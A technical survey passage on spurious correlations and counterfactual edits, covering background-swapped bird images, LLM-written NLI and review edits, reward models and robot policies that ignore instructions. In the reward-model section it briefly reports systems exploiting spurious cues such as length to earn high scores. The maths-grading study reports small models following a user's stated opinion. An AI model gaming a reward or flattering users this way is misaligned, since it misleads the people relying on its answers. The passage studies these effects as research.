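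Rebalancing also needs some examples that already break the correlation. If we remove the 240 mismatched birds from Waterbirds, two of the four groups are empty. Reweighting can't make up for the missing examples, and the background predicts the label in every remaining image. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% under these conditions. Retraining the last layer has one advantage, because the earlier layers have still learned about the bird, but it needs a balanced set that includes mismatched birds.

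### Editing the background

Editing can fill the empty groups. Starting with only the 4,555 matched images, we could copy each one and give the copy the other kind of background. Each background would then have 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, so the background would no longer predict the label, and we wouldn't have to discard any images.

Unlike the edits to film reviews, these edits change the cue and keep the label. Causes that the editor leaves alone therefore keep their weight, whereas they lose it when an edit flips the label without changing them. Unedited cues also keep their weight, which is a drawback. If the photographers had photographed waterbirds mostly in bright light, a classifier could still use the light after every background had changed.

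Cutting out the bird requires an outline of it, which the original bird photographs happened to come with. An image generator can do some of the editing. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a generator makes four versions of each training image, each with a new background and the original label.

In *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023) change an image's internal features instead of making new images. They shift the features towards those of a class the image might be confused with, and keep its label. For example, the features of a dog in water move towards those of a duck, but the image is still labelled as a dog. They derive a formula that approximates the loss for infinitely many shifted copies, so the program doesn't have to generate any. Because the shift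 follows statistical differences between classes, it isn't guaranteed to change only the cue.

### A teacher for edited images

A more general editor may change the true class by accident. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) add a teacher to check for this in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Their method has four steps:

1. A pretrained vision model turns an image into a list of numbers, and the program moves the list along one direction, which ideally stands for a single property such as hair colour.
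2. A second network turns the altered list back into an image.
3. The program keeps the edited image if it looks realistic and has changed the classifier's answer.
4. The teacher judges what changed. If the true class did, the program discards the image. If only a cue did, the image joins the training set with its original label, and the classifier trains further.

Suppose a classifier for blond hair relies on gender. An edit turns a blond woman into a blond man, and the classifier's answer changes to "not blond". The teacher still labels the hair blond, so the edited image becomes a new training example of blond hair.

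Bender and colleagues measure success by gain, the share of the classifier's error that the correction removes, with accuracy averaged equally over the groups. If accuracy rises from 57% to 64%, the error falls from 43% to 36%, a gain of about 16%. They compared gains on two tasks. In Square, an artificial task, the classifier judges the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness agrees with the label in 98% of training images. In the other task, the classifier tells crocodiles from lizards, and the cue is the surroundings. RR-ClArC, in the third row, uses labelled examples of the cue to penalise the classifier for responding to it.

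| Correction | Gain on Square | Gain on crocodiles and lizards |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| Last layer retrained | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| RR-ClArC | 56.2% | 10.7% |
| Edited images with a teacher | 80.1% | 16.3% |

Editing performed best on both tasks, but it corrected only a small part of the error on the real photographs. Bender and colleagues attribute group DRO's weak results to the shortage of counterexamples, which make up 2% of the training images in Square and 5% in Waterbirds. They did not test their method on Waterbirds, where rebalancing works well.

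They also tested a case that rebalancing can't handle. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, they arranged the training set so that the hospital always predicted whether the tissue contained a tumour. Editing gave an average gain of 35.0%, though results varied considerably between runs.

The teacher in that test was a classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. A developer who had such a classifier could just use it, so the experiment shows what good judgements would achieve but not where to get them. The crocodile test used the same kind of teacher. On Square, people made the judgements instead, and they needed to label each direction only once, after looking at a set of before-and-after pairs. This worked as well as the trained teacher. On CelebA, human labelling reduced the gain from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions there mixed several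 properties. The CelebA directions also came from labelled attributes, including gender, so the method still needed labels there.

Editing may also help find cues that nobody suspected. Bender and colleagues ranked thousands of directions by how often an edit along each one changed a classifier's answer. For a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars, one of the top directions produced a view down a receding railway track. The first author marked this direction as spurious, and one round of correction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. A person still had to recognise that the track was irrelevant, but did not have to think of that cue beforehand.

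### Whether to balance everything

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue against extending balancing from one cue to every feature. They are responding to a proposal that every word in a text dataset should be equally common with each label, since any word can mislead in some context.

They first show that balancing single words doesn't go far enough. Suppose the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs. It may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, we would also have to balance pairs of words. But then "not good" would be positive as often as negative, and the model couldn't learn what "not" does. If we keep balancing longer phrases, up to the length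 of the longest text, the labels no longer depend on the text.

Their second objection is that many imperfect correlations are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift. A reader who isn't told how someone felt about a gift should assume they were pleased, but a model trained on perfectly balanced data couldn't make that assumption.

Backgrounds help identify birds, since a bird on a lake is more likely to be a waterbird. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. If the mixture of birds and backgrounds stays the same as in training, retraining therefore triples the number of errors. It is worthwhile only if birds on mismatched backgrounds become more common, or if errors on them matter more.

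The argument is much weaker against balancing a single cue that someone has chosen for a reason. In Waterbirds, for example, nobody balanced the shape of the beak, only the background. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social biases, which developers may want to remove even when they are predictive. They also cite Eisenstein (2022), who concludes that it takes knowledge of the subject to tell which correlations are spurious. Balancing is therefore defensible where that knowledge exists, but a program that balances every cue it can detect cannot tell a spurious cue, such as the lake, from a real one, such as the beak.

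As an alternative, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models abstain when they are unsure. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't show whether the writer was pleased. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". A model this confident in a prediction based on such cues won't abstain when it should.

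### Large pretrained vision models

Models pretrained on huge collections of captioned images can classify birds without any training on Waterbirds, by comparing each image with written descriptions of the classes. They are not exposed to the 95% correlation, but they may have learned a similar one from ordinary photographs. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested one such model, SigLIP, on two versions of Waterbirds. With most wordings of the descriptions, its average accuracy was about 94% on one version and 78% to 81% on the other. The background also affected the model's margin, a measure of its confidence, so a rule that abstains when the margin is small abstains more often for some groups than for others.

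The features in these models are still a good starting point for a correction. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the roughly linear structure of the features in CLIP, a similar model, to make them insensitive to the background. On Waterbirds, this method beat every other in the comparison, including a form of last-layer retraining that needs no group labels in training, which had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. The new method did almost as well when the training set contained no mismatched birds. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network had fallen to 38.4% under that condition.

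## Counterfactual examples written by language models

Hand-made edits are expensive, and the people who write them tend to make the same few kinds of change, so a classifier trained on them can learn to ignore real causes. A language model can write thousands of edits in hours, which largely solves the cost problem. Whether its edits are more varied than human ones depends on how researchers prompt it. It also writes text that doesn't match the new label more often than careful human editors do.

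### Early systems and the size of an edit

*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, one of the largest language models of its time, to write counterfactual examples. On its own, GPT-3 often made the simplest edit. For example, to contradict a premise about taxes of $135, it inserted "not" into the hypothesis "My taxes are $135". To get more varied edits, the researchers gave it words from other sentences.

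A search network first looks through seven or eight million sentences for ones that probably have the opposite label. It learns from existing pairs of originals and edits to rate a text as close to its edited version and far from its paraphrases, which keep the old label. A program then reduces the retrieved sentences to their main words and adds these to GPT-3's prompt, along with four finished examples and the instructions that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton gave their workers. For the example about taxes, the search found a sentence about a sister who had spent over $2,000 on a computer she would probably never use, and GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". In NLI, the number of edits that relied on negation fell from 1,400 to 691, out of more than 9,000 in each case.

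The researchers added about 1,700 reviews of various kinds to an IMDb training set of roughly 24,000. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

| Added reviews | IMDb | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Experts' revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 91.2 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Crowd workers' edits | 91.3 | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
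| GPT-3's edits | 91.1 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-3's edits with retrieved words | 91.2 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

Machine-written edits did at least as well as human ones on text from other sources, but worse on the experts' revisions. The retrieved words helped on Twitter and SST-2 but not on Yelp. The comparison with ordinary data is harder to trust. Adding 7% more film reviews lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points, which is odd, so those reviews may have been an unusually poor choice.

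In NLI, the researchers added 9,500 examples to MNLI and tested the result on HANS, which targets the word-overlap cue. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.6% when GPT-3 made the edits with the help of retrieved words, but fell to 64.4% with its unaided edits, which were narrower. Adding the same number of new pairs from WaNLI, a dataset made with human supervision, gave 70.9%. On most of the other tests, WaNLI and the edits made with retrieved words gave similar results. Machine-written edits therefore did about as well as good ordinary data, but seldom much better.

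*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) does not require edits to be minimal. Its program picks out the things a review sentence is about, such as "movie" and "plot devices". To reverse a negative sentence, a version of GPT-2 trained only on positive reviews writes a new sentence containing those words. In one variant, the new sentence also keeps the longest neutral opening of the old one. In one example, a positive sentence whose writer "can't wait to buy" a game becomes a negative one whose writer "can't recommend it". An earlier program that swapped words for their opposites had changed only "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" in the original sentence, which did not change the opinion of the game.

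Classifiers trained with these rewrites did better than those trained with other automatic edits on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews, where the best methods performed equally well. They also did better than classifiers trained with crowd workers' edits on most of the tests from other sources.

These results favour larger edits, but rewriting a whole sentence can change spurious cues along with the verdict, whereas a minimal edit leaves those cues as they were. Howard and colleagues' method reduces this problem by keeping the nouns, so a word such as "horror" would still appear with both verdicts, but the style can still change. Howard and colleagues also found that the rewrites were useful only if they stayed fairly similar to the originals.

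### Editing the premise around a suspicious phrase

Newer language models follow detailed instructions, so researchers can direct the models' edits at particular cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) does this for SNLI. ELECTRA-Small, a small network, scored 89.4% on SNLI when given both sentences and 61.6% when given only the hypothesis.

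The first step is to find phrases in the hypotheses that predict a label. A common score for this multiplies the number of times a phrase w occurs with a label l by the logarithm of how much the phrase raises that label's probability. Very frequent phrases can score highly even if they predict almost nothing. Román Jaimes therefore takes the logarithm of the count as well:

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)]

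"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the hypotheses, always in contradictions. "In the" occurs about 33,000 times, and 42% of those hypotheses are contradictions, compared with a third of all hypotheses. The older score ranks "in the" above "nobody is", at 3,269 to 1,961. The new score reverses the order, giving "nobody is" 8.3 and "in the" about 2.2. Other phrases near the top are "is sleeping" for contradiction, "a human" for entailment and "tall human" for neutral.

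Next, GPT-5 mini edits examples that contain the top 20 phrases. It is prompted to treat the text as describing a single scene, leave the hypothesis alone, and change as few words of the premise as possible. For a contradiction, the new premise must make the hypothesis physically impossible. For entailment, it must confirm the details of the hypothesis without repeating it. In one example, the premise describes two boys jumping on a trampoline and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside." GPT-5 mini added "inside" to the premise, which changed the label from entailment to contradiction.

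Since the hypothesis doesn't change, "nobody is" now appears equally often with contradiction and entailment. This avoids the problem Joshi and He found in human edits, where workers strengthened the negation cue by inserting "not" into hypotheses.

Two models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judge each edit, and the program keeps it only if both accept it as minimal, natural and correctly labelled. GPT-5 mini therefore judges its own edits. Under the prompt, the judges must also assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene. This rule is partly justified for SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, but in other kinds of text it would turn many neutral pairs into contradictions.

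The process produced 14,631 edits for training. Crowd workers had needed four minutes per sentence, so the same number of edits would take them about 975 hours.

Román Jaimes gave the trained network three more passes of training. One version used only the edits and their originals. The other added an equal number of ordinary pairs, newly drawn for each pass, so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned. The contrast test contained 468 pairs, each an original and its edit, and consistency again means getting both right.

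| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Contrast accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Edits and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. But the same models wrote and judged both the training edits and the contrast test, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to those models. For example, the program swaps entailment and contradiction and changes neutral to one or the other, so an edited pair is never neutral. A network that learned to recognise GPT-5 mini's premises could therefore rule out the neutral label. Tests on human edits, or on HANS, would be better evidence.

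The hypothesis-only network scored 49.3% on the contrast test, just below the 50% maximum that any classifier can score from the unedited text alone, so the phrases still predicted the original labels very well. Román Jaimes describes the score as close to the 41.7% obtainable by always giving the most common label, but the 50% maximum is a better comparison.

### Removing a cue and keeping the label

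These edits change the answer and leave the suspicious phrase in place. *UNMASK* describes a program that does the reverse, removing the phrase and keeping the answer. An invented example shows the difference:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The shop was open all afternoon. | The shop was not open at two. | Contradiction |
| Label flipped, cue kept | The shop closed at noon. | The shop was not open at two. | Entailment |
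| Label kept, cue removed | The shop was open all afternoon. | The shop was closed at two. | Contradiction |

A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will tend to misclassify the second version. It will also become less confident of contradiction in the third version, although nothing relevant has changed, so the third version directly tests whether the classifier uses the word.

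Training on such edits would work like training on the bird photographs with changed backgrounds. It would reduce the model's reliance only on the cue that the edits remove, so somebody has to find that cue first.

The program begins by showing a language model batches of training examples without their labels. The model proposes surface patterns, such as the hypothesis being more than 1.5 times as long as the premise, and writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example. For MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and faulty code. The program then looked for patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, checked that the association held in another part, and selected ten.

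An association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses the pattern. The program therefore has GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears and the label stays the same. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still fits. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Finally, the program measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label has fallen. These are five of the ten patterns:

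| Pattern | Associated label | Average fall | Classifiers found to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis much longer than premise | Neutral | 11.1 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 6.7 points | BERT |
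| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.4 points | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The last pattern in the table had the strongest association with its label but failed, which the researchers take as evidence that a strong association isn't enough. But its average fall was larger than that of the pattern above it, which passed. The last pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a reliable result.

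In a hand check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept their label. But an edit usually removes several patterns at once, so the measured fall is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. The program also can't find a cue that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a writer's tone.

The researchers used the confirmed patterns to sort the training data into groups, rather than training on the edits. This replaces the hand-made group labels that rebalancing normally needs. Down-weighting the examples that these patterns predict well raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. On a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

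The method can confirm that a classifier depends on a word, but a person still has to judge whether it should. In the comments, seven of the method's ten patterns concerned identity or related issues, including mentions of race and religion, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often exactly what makes a comment toxic. Removing them lowered the probability of toxicity by 67 points.

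### Editing the question instead of the training data

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) apply counterfactual edits when the model is already in use. An editing program makes one version of the input for each value of a known cue, and the final answer is the average of the model's answers to these versions. If the cue is gender, the model receives the same biography once about a man and once about a woman.

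Suppose a model learns to tell attorneys from paralegals using data in which 95% of attorneys are men and 95% of paralegals are women. Under the study's assumptions, the cue multiplies the odds that the content alone would justify:

odds given the whole text = odds given the content × P(cue | attorney) / P(cue | paralegal)

Suppose the job details in one biography make the odds of an attorney three to one, or 75%. If the person is a man, the cue multiplies those odds by 19, and the model predicts 98%. If the person is a woman, the cue divides them by 19, and the model predicts 14%. The plain average of the two is 56%, whether the original biography was about a man or a woman. For a biography whose job details justify 25%, the average is 44%. Averaging therefore ranks the two biographies correctly but leaves both probabilities too close to 50%.

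The solution is to weight each version by the probability of its gender among people with those job details in the training data. Here the weights are 72.5% and 27.5%, which give exactly 75%. Users don't have the training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each version of the text. They use this estimate only if it passes several checks that need no labels, and otherwise use the plain average.

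They tested the method on biographies and on grading solutions to maths problems. In the maths task, the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". They used six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, both as released and after fine-tuning on data in which the cue predicted the label well. In the test data, they reversed the relationship between the cue and the label. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing would give 0.5.

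| Models and task | Unedited input | With edits | Models trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, maths | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned, biographies | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| As released, maths | 0.11 | 0.61 | – |
| As released, biographies | 0.76 | 0.79 | – |

The models as released had not been trained on the planted cues that the fine-tuned models had learned. In the maths task they still followed the user's opinion almost as closely as the fine-tuned models did, and their rankings were far worse than guesses. Gender had only a small effect on the models as released. Agreement with the user is therefore a strong cue in these models without special training, but the models are small, and the study doesn't show how strong the cue is in the best current systems.

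Removing the cue doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. The released models were still poor at grading maths, scoring 0.61. Deleting the opinion worked about as well for ranking (0.62), though averaging over all three opinions gave more accurate probabilities. The method also requires someone to name the cue in advance, and the model has to answer once for every version.

### Edits that do not earn their label

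An edit meant to flip the label can fail by leaving a classifier's prediction unchanged, or by changing the prediction without changing the correct answer. A program that checks edits by running the classifier can detect only the first failure.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, write edits directly in English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The edits changed a BERT classifier's prediction in 34% to 51% of NLI cases and in 73% to 92% of cases where the task was to identify a sentence's topic. Wang and colleagues report that many of the topic edits left the true topic unchanged, so the higher figures don't mean that those edits were correct.

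Some failures were easy to recognise. The models returned the original text unchanged in 6.7% of topic cases and 2.1% of NLI cases, and sometimes answered in the wrong language, usually English. Other outputs added "not" without changing the answer, or added a statement that conflicted with the rest of the text.

The researchers then trained classifiers on all six languages, with and without the edits. These are the accuracies with edits from the largest model, in per cent:

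| Language | NLI, originals | NLI, with edits | Topics, originals | Topics, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | 74.6 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| German | 67.6 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Spanish | 68.7 | 71.3 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Arabic | 63.2 | 64.8 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Hindi | 62.0 | 62.5 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | 55.2 | 78.8 | 73.7 |

In NLI, the edits helped in five languages but hurt in Swahili, the language the models write worst. Most of the differences on the topic task come down to one or two test sentences. The edits also roughly doubled the training set, and the study did not test adding ordinary examples instead, so even the gains in English may have little to do with the editing. On a small test of human-edited English NLI pairs, which such training ought to help with, accuracy stayed at 38% or fell. Filtering out unchanged copies and answers in the wrong language raised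 accuracy by 0.2 points in English and by more than 2 points in Hindi and Swahili.

In the hand-checked samples from Dixit and colleagues, 41% of the film-review edits and 40% of the NLI edits had the wrong label, yet both sets improved most results. One reason the wrong labels didn't do more harm is that the edits were a small addition. About 700 wrong labels among 26,000 reviews is less than 3%.

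The earlier example of 1,000 cases and their flipped copies suggests another reason, which is that random failures weaken the evidence for the cause but don't make the cue useful again. Over all 2,000 cases, the recorded cause was right 96% of the time and the cue 50%. Suppose 40% of the copies are failures, in which the label has flipped but the cause has not. The recorded cause is right in only 4% of those, so its overall accuracy falls to about 78%, while the cue's stays at 50%.

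Faulty edits do more harm when they follow a pattern. If a model often adds "not" without changing the correct answer, and the program labels the results as contradictions, the edits strengthen the spurious link between negation and contradiction. Filtering by a classifier's prediction can make this worse, because a classifier that relies on "not" will change its answer when the word appears, and the filter will keep those edits.

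*Macro* trains a language model to write better counterfactual edits. The model writes several versions of each edit, and a program scores them by whether they change the model's answer and how little they alter the text. Further training then makes the model favour edits like the best version over those like the worst. Unchanged copies became 58% less common, and outputs in the wrong language about 50% less common. Using the edits as training data raised average accuracy from 92.5% to 93.1% in classifying topics and from 76.9% to 77.2% in classifying Bible verses, whereas edits from a plain prompt lowered it by 0.7 and 1.7 points. The gains are small, and because the same model writes the edits and provides the answers used to judge them, the edits can still reflect spurious cues it relies on.

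### Learning from pairwise preferences

Developers often train a system with a reward model, which scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same question, with a label for the better one, and its training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. Developers then train the system to get high scores. If the reward model has learned a spurious cue, such as length, the system will learn to produce more of it. Bad long responses may be rare in the original pairs but common once the system has learned to write at length.

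In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien and colleagues studied this problem in simulated robot tasks, such as feeding a person. As in the brake light example, high held-out accuracy did not ensure good behaviour. The reward models predicted preferences accurately on held-out pairs, but robots trained to maximise the learned rewards often did the task badly. Irrelevant input features, errors in the preferences and missing information about the robot's situation all made this more likely. The robots moved into situations unlike those in the training pairs, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low.

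Preference data for language models contain many possible cues. *UNMASK* applied the first part of its program to RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. In different parts of the collection, length, headings and list formatting helped to predict which response was better. Among the safety questions, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which may not be spurious because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. These results concern only the data, since *UNMASK* didn't test any reward model in this part.

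One remedy, *RRM* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), reuses existing responses. It pairs a response to the question with a response to a different question and labels the relevant one as better. If both responses come from other questions, the pair is labelled a tie. A long, well-formatted response is therefore labelled worse or tied whenever it doesn't answer the question, which makes length and format less useful as cues. Accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same collection, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of length-adjusted comparisons, up from 33.5% with the ordinary reward model. However, irrelevance is easy to detect, so these pairs provide little evidence about whether the longer of two relevant answers is better.

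Srivastava and colleagues address that case with generated text in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that should decide which answer to a question is better, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, producing a pair in which one answer is clearly preferable. Crome also generates pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. It improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in one category by up to 13.2%.

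Crome works without a list of spurious cues, but it requires a complete list of causes. If the list for a medical question includes accuracy but omits a warning about dosage, two answers that differ in that warning could be labelled a tie. The reward model would then learn to ignore the warning even though it matters, much as Joshi and He's classifiers learned to ignore a cause that editors had left unchanged.

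## Robots that ignore the instruction: counterfactual labels for the same scene

Causal confusion also affects robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose every training image of a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". A vision-language-action model (VLA) can then fit all the demonstrations by predicting the movement from the image alone and ignoring the instruction. The instruction is a cause of the movement, because a different one would have changed what the demonstrator did. The overall appearance of the scene is only a spurious cue to the task. Hiding the image would not solve the problem, because the robot needs it to find the handle.

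Such data are common because operators usually set up a scene and then repeat one task in it. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a limit on information. Once the image is known, the instruction can't add more information about the action than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction itself. The limit is 3.3 bits for a scene with ten equally common tasks, about 0.3 bits if one task makes up 95% of the demonstrations and another 5%, and zero if there is only one task.

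### Removing the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three trained VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks for a robot arm. They ran each model with the usual instruction and with none. These are the percentages of successful trials in LIBERO's four suites:

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
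| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

The Goal suite is different because all ten of its tasks take place in the same scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that a policy given unreadable instructions in this suite carries out one default task, such as turning on the stove. That task is correct one time in ten, which matches the scores of about 10%.

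A low score without the instruction doesn't prove that a model follows instructions, because a blank instruction may disrupt the model simply by being unlike anything in its training data. This could explain π0's results. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model without instructions from the start. It succeeded in 90.2% of Spatial trials, 99.6% of Object trials and 86.0% of Long trials, but only 9.8% of Goal trials. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, it scored 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

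Instructions mattered more in two large collections of real robot recordings, where the training loss was 0.13 without them and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but the first is about 60% higher. Their better evidence is that the model trained without instructions almost never succeeded in an unfamiliar simulator.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

These results show that the image is often sufficient, but they don't show what a robot does when the image and the instruction point to different tasks. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test this. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot 50 new tasks that are possible in them, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. They ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the robot did the instructed task or the one it had learned in that scene.

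π0.5 did the instructed task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Some of these failures could be due to a lack of skill, because a robot may go to the right object and drop it. But π0.5 touched the instructed object in only 30.8% of trials, so it usually failed before skill in handling the object could matter.

The researchers then removed the cue, the old task's object, from 15 of the scenes. π0.5's success at the instructed tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Scenes with fewer objects are also easier in other ways, but the size of the change suggests that π0.5 could already do many of these tasks when nothing prompted the old behaviour. *InstructMove* (2026) supports this by showing that π0.5 could use a valid description to find a new target in scenes where the right action is impossible to infer without the text.

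Fang and colleagues saw the same thing happen on a real robot arm. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. A policy that ignores the instruction and always picks the middle cup fits 20 of these 22 demonstrations. When they asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight out of ten trials. In another test, they trained it to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they asked it to put only the apple on the tray, it often added the banana too.

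### How CAST adds instructions and movements

The obvious remedy is to add examples in which the same scene comes with a different instruction and a different movement. This is the robot version of rewriting a film review to reverse its verdict. Recording such examples by hand is slow, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate them from existing recordings. For a wheeled robot, the method works as follows:

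1. A program cuts each recorded path into short pieces wherever the robot's heading changes sharply. It gives each piece one of six simple commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.
2. A small policy learns to carry out these commands from the camera image. The program derived the commands from the movements themselves, so the image can't replace them as a guide to the action.
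3. At each boundary between pieces, a vision-language model looks at the image and the original instruction. It proposes something else the robot could have done there, and names the simple command that would begin it.
4. The small policy generates eight steps of movement for that command. These become an alternative ending to the recorded path, labelled with the new instruction.

For example, if the robot turned right towards a hallway, the model might propose going to a door on the left, with the command "turn left". The VLA then trains on one image with two instructions and two movements. The new instruction and movement are counterfactual labels, since the robot never received that instruction or made that movement.

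Most navigation recordings had no instructions, so the vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote instructions for what the robot really did. After filtering, the dataset contained 16,000 paths with 65,000 such instructions, plus 86,000 alternative endings. For robot arms, Glossop and colleagues used 60,000 recordings that already had instructions and generated about 500,000 alternatives. If the original task was to put corn in a pot and there was also a plate on the table, an alternative might be to put the corn on the plate.

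### The mutual-information argument

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let o be the image, ℓ the instruction, a the movement and c the simple command that describes the movement. H stands for uncertainty, in bits. They show that

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

The left side is the information the instruction gives about the movement when the image is known. It is at least as large as the variety of commands that occur with that image, minus the uncertainty about the command that remains after reading the instruction. CAST raises the first term by adding different movements for the same image, and keeps the second low by giving each added movement its own instruction.

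If a robot always went straight at a certain junction, both terms are zero. If we add one left turn and one right turn for every straight path, and every instruction makes the direction clear, the bound rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If 30% of the instructions were paired with one of the two wrong directions, the bound would fall to 0.40 bits.

The bound concerns the training data, and Glossop and colleagues acknowledge that its link to a trained robot's behaviour is only heuristic. Any consistent link between words and movements also raises the bound, even a wrong one. If "go to the chair" always came with a left turn at a junction where the chair is on the right, the bound would be just as high. The accuracy of the labels therefore has to be checked separately.

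Eleven people judged 440 labels from the navigation data. They accepted a label only if the objects it mentioned were present and it correctly described the movement and its relation to the scene. They accepted about 60% of the labels for recorded paths and about 70% of the counterfactual ones. The most common fault in the counterfactual examples was an ending that would probably have led to a collision. As with wrongly labelled text from language models, such errors do less harm when they aren't systematically biased towards the spurious cue.

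### Tests in corridors, a kitchen and a park

Glossop and colleagues trained one VLA with the counterfactual labels and an otherwise identical one without them. They tested both on a wheeled robot with 27 instructions, five times each, in an office corridor, a kitchen area and a park. A third system kept the small policy from the second step and had a vision-language model choose its commands during the run. Adding up the results for each instruction gives these totals:

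| Type of instruction | VLA with counterfactual labels | VLA without them | Commands chosen during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24/45 | 7/45 | 7/45 |
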